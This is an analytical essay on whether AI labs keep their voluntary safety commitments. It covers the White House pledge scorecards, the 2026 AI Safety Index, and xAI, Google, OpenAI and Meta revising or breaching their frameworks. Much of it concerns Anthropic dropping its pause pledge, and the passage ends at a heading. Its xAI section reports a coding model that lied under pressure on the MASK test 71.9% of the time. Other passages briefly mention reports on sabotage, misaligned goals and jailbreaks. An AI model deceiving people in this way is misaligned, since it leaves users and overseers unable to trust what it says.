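These cases are a biased sample of launches, because employees have more reason to call a journalist about a launch they think was reckless than about one where their manager quietly agreed to another month of tests. If the company hadn't announced a date, outsiders won't notice that delay either.

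Suppose labs find a serious problem before 40 launches. They postpone 30 before announcing a date and rush the other 10. Staff leak half of the rushed cases and none of the postponements. Outsiders then see five rushed launches and no postponements, although the labs postponed three-quarters of the launches. The real share could also be much lower, and outsiders would see the same leaks.

Some hidden delays have become public later. OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 happened mostly before the public knew the model existed. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid speeding up a race between labs. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had started that race. Labs had fewer rivals then, so we can't infer from these examples how often they wait now.

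Public delays have the opposite bias. A lab gains some goodwill by saying it postponed a launch for safety and nothing by saying the product was mediocre, so when both are true it has an incentive to cite safety. OpenAI's safety explanation for delaying its open-weight model is more convincing than most because the company later published the kind of test it said it needed time for.

Labs can also choose not to announce dates, but an internal deadline can still put pressure on staff. This happened at OpenAI with GPT-4o, which had no public date that the company would have been embarrassed to miss. To tell whether an internal deadline had limited testing, an outsider would need to know when the lab set it, when testers got the final model, and what they would have done with another month.

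## How often do AI labs keep their safety promises, and how do they fall short?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI labs keep their safety promises, because many promises are too vague to check and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Two scorecards still help show which promises companies leave undocumented. Watchdog groups have also described individual failures in enough detail for us to check some against the labs' own documents.

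### Scoring the White House promises

The most thorough scoring exercise is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It covers the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024, and splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks. To pass the check on their promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, companies had to have published something that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority.

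Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and check, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, so many of the checks were evidently hard to judge. Two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time, because companies passed about half the checks. The researchers settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

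The average company scored 53% on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Meta with 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. xAI has no score because it never signed the commitments.

No company passed the check on helping citizens understand AI. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for catching insiders who might steal or leak a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the checks on sharing information with the government and on testing for every risk the commitments named. OpenAI failed the check on empowering trust and safety teams, despite its high total score.

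Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Three companies passed two of the three checks, and the other two that scored above zero must have passed one each, which makes eight passes out of 48, or about 17%.

A company can fail a check without breaking its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and describing a company's security in full may help thieves. The study could also be too generous. Companies that don't make audio or images automatically passed most of the watermarking checks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

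A pass also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway, since it helps sell the models. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of checks for which a company had published supporting evidence, and the share of promises kept could be higher or lower.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

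| Lab | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |

These grades cover safety practice in general, so a lab could get a poor one without breaking any promise. The finding most relevant to promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed pledges to pause. Anthropic's change is easy to confirm because the company announced it. For the other three, the detailed discussion attributes the claim to a single reviewer. Other reviewers may well have agreed, but the finding doesn't show how many did.

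The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence.

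The reviewers' grading sheets also mistakenly list xAI's framework from August 2025, although the company had published a newer one in December. Both contain the same numerical limits, so the mistake probably didn't change xAI's grade much.

Mistral, a French company that received an F, told Axios that the index penalises open models, for which customers can build their own safety controls. Axios quoted no reply from the four labs that the institute accused of weakening their pledges, though all four had answered the institute's survey.

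### Seven promises

Individual cases show more about how promises fail. The last column of the table matches each case to the closest outcome described for Tarn, the invented company with the June launch date.

| Promise | What happened | Company's reply | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI would publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Draft in February, final version in August | No reason given in the final version | Quiet revision of a date |
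| Google would report publicly on major new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came about three weeks after release | The card was "forthcoming" | Corner-cutting |
| Google would test again after a material improvement | It updated Deep Think without publishing new tests | Existing tests applied, and it had run extra ones | Possibly corner-cutting |
| xAI would keep dishonesty below 50% on a test | It released a model that scored 71.9% | The model was for coding | Open breach, close to corner-cutting |
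| OpenAI would give 20% of its computing power to one research problem | The team reportedly never got it | It was committed to 20% for safety across the company | Quiet revision |
| Google DeepMind would pause or take other steps if protections weren't ready | Later versions made pausing optional | Its measures do less good if rivals don't adopt them | Partly quiet revision |
| Meta would stop developing a critically dangerous model | A new framework replaced the old one | None quoted by Axios | Unclear |

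### Late documents

The frameworks promised at Seoul were due before the Paris summit, by 10 February 2025 according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise.

xAI had published only a draft. In it, xAI (2025) said that the framework would apply to future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. Most of the important numbers were placeholders, such as a limit of "<X%" on lying. The watchdog counted the three months from 10 February, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that 10 May had passed without a final version. It finally appeared on 20 August, six months after the summit and three months after xAI's own deadline.

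The final version was also weaker than the draft in places. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August, xAI (2025) wrote only that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. xAI also dropped its statement that safeguards were adequate only if a model stayed within the stated limits.

xAI also dropped the draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge, which included 15% on a virology test and 65% on a test of hazardous biology. Grok 4, the company's main model in the summer of 2025, scored 55% and 87% on these tests, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The final framework instead required the company's systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This may be a better rule, because a filter can block dangerous answers that a model is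 capable of giving. The earlier numbers were only examples, so xAI didn't break a promise by dropping them.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July, before it had a final framework with actual limits, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did so without a safety report. We don't know whether anyone at xAI delayed the framework so that its limits wouldn't apply to the launch. Otherwise, competition doesn't obviously explain the delay, because writing a nine-page policy shouldn't have driven customers away.

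Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on major new models. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published a short card in mid-April, after saying that it considered the release experimental.

The White House commitments set no deadline for these reports, so Google could argue that it kept its promise. But people could already use the model, whatever Google called it. Tarn similarly called its launch a "preview". Google may have tested Gemini thoroughly, but outsiders couldn't examine the results until after the launch. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late.

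### When do old tests cover a new product?

In February 2026 Google faced a question about whether it needed to repeat its evaluations. Its framework requires them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings.

On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that works for longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported the launch.

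Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update, and Google gave it a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but the timing and test scores don't prove it. Deep Think may outscore Gemini 3 Pro only because it spends more computing power on each question.

Google's first reply would be weak even if it was accurate. The clause Gallagher quotes is about how much the product's performance improves, and a better way of running an old model can improve it a great deal. The second reply is stronger. If the additional evaluations covered the framework's severe risks and Google finished them before launch, it met this clause, which doesn't mention publication. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had, because Google hadn't published the evaluations. OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over what its framework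 required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's August 2025 framework contained something unusual, a precise limit that outsiders could check. It concerned MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then separately ask what it believes. They count how often the first answer contradicts the second. To deploy a system, xAI required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2".

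Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

xAI's explanation was that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher describes this as an argument that the limit didn't apply to the model. The card is actually less direct than that, because xAI never mentioned the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was right that the company didn't acknowledge a violation. The Information later reported the breach as well.

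The framework had no exemption for coding models. It allowed that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risk shown by one test, but xAI didn't use that provision in the card. xAI also wrote there that it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Honesty matters in coding too, since a coding agent that lies about whether its program works could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about history.

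The MASK result doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. xAI suggested that its safety training may have raised the model's dishonesty rate by teaching it to answer any request that showed no clear harmful intent. A model that plays a dishonest role when told to might therefore fail MASK without being inclined to deceive people in ordinary use. If so, xAI had a reason to choose a better test, and it could have said so when it announced the release.

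The later record is more mixed:

| Date | Framework or model | Limit or reported dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft framework | Placeholder, with 50% as an example |
| 20 August 2025 | Final framework | Below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% in thinking mode, 46% without |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised framework | Below 50% |
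| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version of the test |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised framework | No number |

xAI said in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had measured the model's behaviour in line with its framework. The rates for Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Gallagher mistakenly calls the model's 49% an honesty rate. Although that score is just below the limit, there is no evidence that xAI adjusted the test to get it, and Grok 4 had earlier scored 43%.

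xAI (2025) kept the limit when it rewrote the framework in December to comply with California's new law. In the June version, xAI (2026) removed it, along with the limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. The company now says it will release a model only if it judges the risks to be "acceptable". The new text doesn't tell readers that the numbers have gone or explain why. xAI still measures dishonesty, since SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, includes a test called MASK-Rectified.

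The original breach may have happened because nobody checked the coding model's release against the framework. xAI published the limit only six days before the card, when the model must have been nearly finished. If its staff had compared the model with the limit, they could have set a different limit or written an exemption. The 2026 index also found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached limit to a decision about release. Competition could explain why xAI didn't retrain the model, since that would have taken time, but it doesn't explain well why xAI published a limit the model would breach. It doesn't explain the June change well either, because the last rate in the table was far below the limit.

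We know that xAI exceeded its own limit only because it published the result. A company with the same result would have looked better if it had set no limit or kept the result private.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

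The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

OpenAI's promise was hard to check from the start. Suppose a lab with 1,000 chips promises a team 20% of them over four years. It could give the team 200 chips immediately, or very little for three years and a lot in the fourth. If the lab grows to 10,000 chips, 200 is only 2% of the total, but it still satisfies the promise. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so a slow start didn't strictly break its promise. Dissolving the team after ten months made OpenAI much less likely to keep the promise.

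OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That August, he wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

The previous July, OpenAI had promised computing power for research on controlling future systems. The new promise could also include ordinary work, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. It may involve more computing power, because it isn't tied to what OpenAI had in 2023. But it was a quiet revision, because Altman presented it as the same promise, and a reader who hadn't seen the original wouldn't know that anything had changed.

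Competition is enough to explain this. After ChatGPT's success, every chip the Superalignment team used was one OpenAI couldn't use to train or run its products. The White House study doesn't cover OpenAI's separate promise of chips to the team, so the company could come first in that study whether or not it kept the promise.

### Rewritten frameworks

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set out what Google would do if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready. To keep any model from becoming dangerous without protections, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. Even this version therefore didn't strictly require a pause.

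In the second version of its framework, from February 2025, Google said only that its response *may* involve putting deployment or development on hold. It also added a competitor clause, under which its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Google argued that some protections benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. This is partly right. If Google guards a dangerous model and a rival gives away an equally capable one, criminals will use the rival's. But Google's protections would still help while its model was ahead, which is also when Google would give up the most by keeping its promise.

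By July 2026, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute had judged that Google had "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments. That seems a little strong for the 2025 wording, which kept the option of a pause, but the reviewer was assessing a later version, from April 2026. That version also covers more than the earlier ones, including manipulation, models that work against their developers, and models Google uses only internally. It added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. However, the institute found it unclear who at Google could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

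Google published each new version of its safety framework, so anyone could compare them. Its own summaries were less helpful. Zhu found that the "sharpened" threshold was vaguer than before, a change Google made quietly.

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its rules were unusually simple. Meta would stop developing a model if the risk was critical, and wouldn't release one if the risk was high. Risk was critical if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes Meta had listed, and Meta couldn't reduce that risk.

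In April 2026 Meta replaced this with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The same reviewer said that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments, but the institute's findings don't quote the relevant clause. The institute's evidence suggests that one part of the new framework is stricter, because the risk now also counts as critical if "continued development" of a model "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. This would include a model that made an attack much easier, even if attackers had other ways to carry it out.

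A stricter definition doesn't help much if nobody outside Meta can tell when a model meets it. Meta links its risk levels for cyberattacks to scores on particular tests, but for chemical and biological weapons it has disclosed neither the tests nor the scores that would count as dangerous. Reviewers also complained that the framework narrows the range of risks it covers and that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

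Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the new title makes the changes harder to trace because a reader has to know that the two are connected before comparing them. To show that Meta weakened its promise to stop, a critic would need to compare the old and new instructions for a critical risk. A change in the definition of critical risk isn't enough on its own, since it could make Meta stop more often.

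## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both call the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, doesn't contain that commitment.

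Anthropic mainly cited competition, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that he thought Anthropic had no realistic way to meet the policy's later requirements, and that the prospect of a pause put pressure on staff to conclude that models weren't dangerous.

Anthropic had revised the policy three times before this, and it made four more revisions by July 2026.

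| Version | Date | What Anthropic loosened or removed | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | The pledge, thresholds and testing schedule |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Testing interval, sixfold safety margin, limits on the competitor clause | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
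| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Protection against theft by skilled insiders | Nothing substantial |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | General pledge to pause | Risk reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Nothing clear-cut | A statement that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Nothing | Oversight powers for the company's trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Advanced weapons threshold now requires a model to replace top specialists | The same threshold now covers somewhat smaller disasters |
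| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Access to unredacted risk reports for all regular staff | A duty to disclose redactions |

### The first three revisions

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, though the old text arguably required an update. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

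Outsiders would probably never have found these lapses, so Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them. But in three of the four cases, it responded by changing the rule. It allowed six months between rounds of tests, stopped requiring tests to be set in advance, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it promised to keep better track of the gaps.

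Finishing tests three days late is a poor reason to extend the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic's better argument was that, under the quarterly schedule, teams had tested often at the expense of testing well. It also kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute would trigger new tests. The risk is that staff could keep improving a model for six months before anyone tested it again.

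Version 2.0 also widened the competitor clause. Williams and Freund compare the wording in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

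The difference would matter a lot if a respectable rival were about to release a model as good at biology as Tarn's but with weaker filters. Tarn would still have to finish its own filters before launching under the first wording, but might not have to under the second. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, which helps explain why so many people thought the pledge was unconditional.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models that needed the level below, so the tests for ASL-4 should have been ready before the first ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels.

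Anthropic disclosed the decision in the policy's changelog. On its website, though, it called the revision "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds but not the promise it had dropped.

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers from whom the ASL-3 security standard must protect model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

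Anthropic said that insiders weren't important to the threats the standard addressed, because help with weapons was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions, than through stolen weights. Karnofsky later gave a different account, saying that some staff had believed the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He thought this protection would have been unrealistic in the time available.

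The protection may have been both unnecessary and infeasible. But it's hard to be confident in a company's finding that a protection is unnecessary when the company would otherwise soon have had to provide it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its old requirements for more capable models are now industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. The policy's categories no longer include nuclear and radiological risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

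Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept a senior official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

The main additions are risk reports and a roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report assessing the overall risks from its models, including some it uses only internally. If a report covers models above Anthropic's highest research threshold and leaves out important information, the company must ask for a public outside review. The roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

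Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse.

These exceptions reverse the burden of proof. Suppose Tarn's safeguards aren't ready and it can't find out how well its rivals protect their models. Tarn would have to wait under a policy like the old one, because it lacks the evidence to use the competitor clause, but it could go ahead under one like version 3.0, because it has no evidence that would require a delay. Labs usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so this case is probably the most common.

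### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had helped to invent the kind of policy he was now rewriting, working on the idea with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its version, and published a long personal defence of version 3.0 when it came out.

Karnofsky began with what the old policy had achieved. Anthropic had required strong filters for models above its weapons threshold, so its researchers made the filters a priority. Other teams then had to build them into products, keep the costs down and deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and a clear company-wide requirement helped get them to cooperate. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have reached the same level of protection, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort. He is more doubtful about security, where he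 worries that the focus on model weights took attention away from less glamorous work against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic couldn't meet the policy's later requirements. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it by a similar amount.

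Anthropic supported this by citing a report from RAND, a research organisation, which called RAND's SL5 security level "currently not possible". But the new policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, and Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's next security standard. The RAND quotation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's next requirement was impossible. Karnofsky's judgement covers that requirement, but it depends on his knowledge of the company, which outsiders can't check.

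Karnofsky then argued that these requirements had begun to distort Anthropic's assessments of its own models. If staff decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He described enormous pressure to declare models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. The bank staff who avoided risky ratings faced the same kind of pressure.

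He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. His account of the pressure is more convincing than this reassurance, because he had less reason to invent something that made his employer look bad.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would work as a warning to the world. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite supporting a large laboratory trial. He expected a company that paused in this situation to look alarmist while its rivals gained ground.

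He therefore wanted to let staff describe the risks honestly without automatically triggering a pause, and to drive safety work with ambitious but achievable goals. He called it an open question whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old requirements. He thought much of the old policy's force had come from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and that the roadmap could preserve this pressure.

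#### Would a pause make the world less safe?

Suppose an AI lab called Tarn and three rivals each create a 1% chance of a catastrophe, or about 4% in total. If Tarn pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the combined risk from the three rivals by more than one percentage point. This could happen if Tarn's safety research stopped, or if its customers moved to the rivals and paid for faster development.

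Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, they would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful developers would set the pace. That may be right, but the company did not estimate either effect. Its argument is weakest for a short pause, because Anthropic would lose few researchers and little of its competitive position.

### Do the dates fit?

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic also wrote that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

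Two weeks later, Anthropic removed this threshold. Version 3.0 has a single research threshold, for models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously used that measure for the higher of its two research thresholds.

Crossing the lower threshold wouldn't by itself have forced Anthropic to pause, although the company appears to have moved the line just as its model was reaching it. Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. It had already promised a similar report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. The change spared Anthropic a difficult formal judgement, but probably not much work or delay.

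Karnofsky wrote that he started pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6. If so, that model can't have prompted the rewrite, although it may have affected how quickly Anthropic finished it.

Anthropic published version 2.2 three months after he started, and it still contained the pledge. Anyone who read it that May could not have known that a leading figure in the work on the policy wanted to remove its central promise. Although one employee's opinion isn't a company decision and a change this large takes time, Anthropic could have told people that it was reconsidering the pledge.

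#### What counts as doubling progress?

Anthropic rewrote its new research threshold twice in less than five months. In April, it clarified that AI had to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two years of progress into one, a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

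In July, Anthropic added that a model doesn't meet this condition if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because one year at ninefold equals two years at threefold (3 × 3 = 9). But progress is no faster than before, so the model doesn't meet the condition.

Anthropic's reason was that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't good evidence of that. Under the July version, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Still, AI could account for a large share of the company's progress without meeting either condition.

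#### Competition or bias?

Competition explains the decision better than escalation does. Anthropic abandoned a commitment it judged to be failing, which is de-escalation. Under escalation, self-justification should have led Karnofsky to defend a policy he had helped design, and sunk costs should have led Anthropic to keep working towards requirements it no longer thought it could meet.

But Anthropic did not yet have to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors. It wrote in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Competition explains why the company expected the pledge to become too damaging to keep, but not why it removed the pledge in February 2026. Karnofsky said Anthropic acted early because the old requirements were already distorting safety work and because waiting until the last possible moment would set a worse example.

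### What did critics object to?

Many critics were angry about how Anthropic had let people interpret the pledge. Williams and Freund write that many people thought it was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anyone who joined the company or defended it in public because of the pledge had relied on a weaker commitment than they realised. Meanwhile, Anthropic had more than two years to benefit from the promise, much as companies gained from announcing emissions targets.

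Williams and Freund published their analysis through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but they speak only for themselves. They disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic could have honoured the pledge, kept it but used the competitor clause when the pledge became inconvenient, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They preferred the last option because they considered it more honest than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow.

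They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted a lot of attention and possibly regulators. They expected a much weaker reaction if the company stated in a published risk report that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway.

They also proposed less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made by itself, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required a pause. Competition may explain why Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, but it doesn't easily explain why the company didn't make these smaller ones.

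They also worried that other labs would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, but nothing shows that it was following Anthropic.

The most public attack came in November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that safety researchers signed the statement alongside people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and that the center listed the dropped pause commitments among its complaints.

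*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February rewrite on the day it took effect, so "quietly" doesn't describe the rewrite as a whole well. It better fits some of the smaller changes, including many of the 58 that Zhu classed as silent in version 3.0.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the company's record a month earlier. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that he pointed to Anthropic holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled from China. The Mythos delay shows that Anthropic can hold a model back without a general pledge, but without one it is free to decide differently about the next model.

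In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) took a position between the two. He credited Anthropic with sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, and thought its safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. A company can be safer than its rivals and still not safe enough, so Amodei's examples don't address everything in the statement.

### What has Anthropic delivered since?

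Anthropic published its first roadmap and risk report with version 3.0. By 2 April, it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing its data retention rules could improve safeguards.

These were fairly easy goals, since a company can launch a project without getting any results from it. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of launching projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Other goals are harder, such as having its internal testing find more ways round its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Progress on goals like this would be better evidence that the roadmap can replace a requirement to finish safeguards before launch.

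Anthropic has also invited more outside scrutiny than the policy required. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 after getting access to an unredacted copy. METR then examined Anthropic's argument in the February risk report that its models posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this argument.

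In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to choose only sympathetic reviewers. In September, Amodei also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

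In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". This fits Karnofsky's prediction that staff would admit to risks more easily once doing so no longer threatened to stop development. But the change is one small step on a scale that Anthropic controls, so it's weak evidence that the pressure has gone.

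In late October, Mowshowitz noted that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report. METR's earlier review of the February report is the kind of scrutiny the new system should produce. The evaluators saw material the public couldn't and reported that part of Anthropic's case was inadequate. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model after a critical review.

Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that apply to everyone. Amodei has since done more of this in public. In September he called for a slower race towards superintelligence, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. But the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

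### Was it an honest revision?

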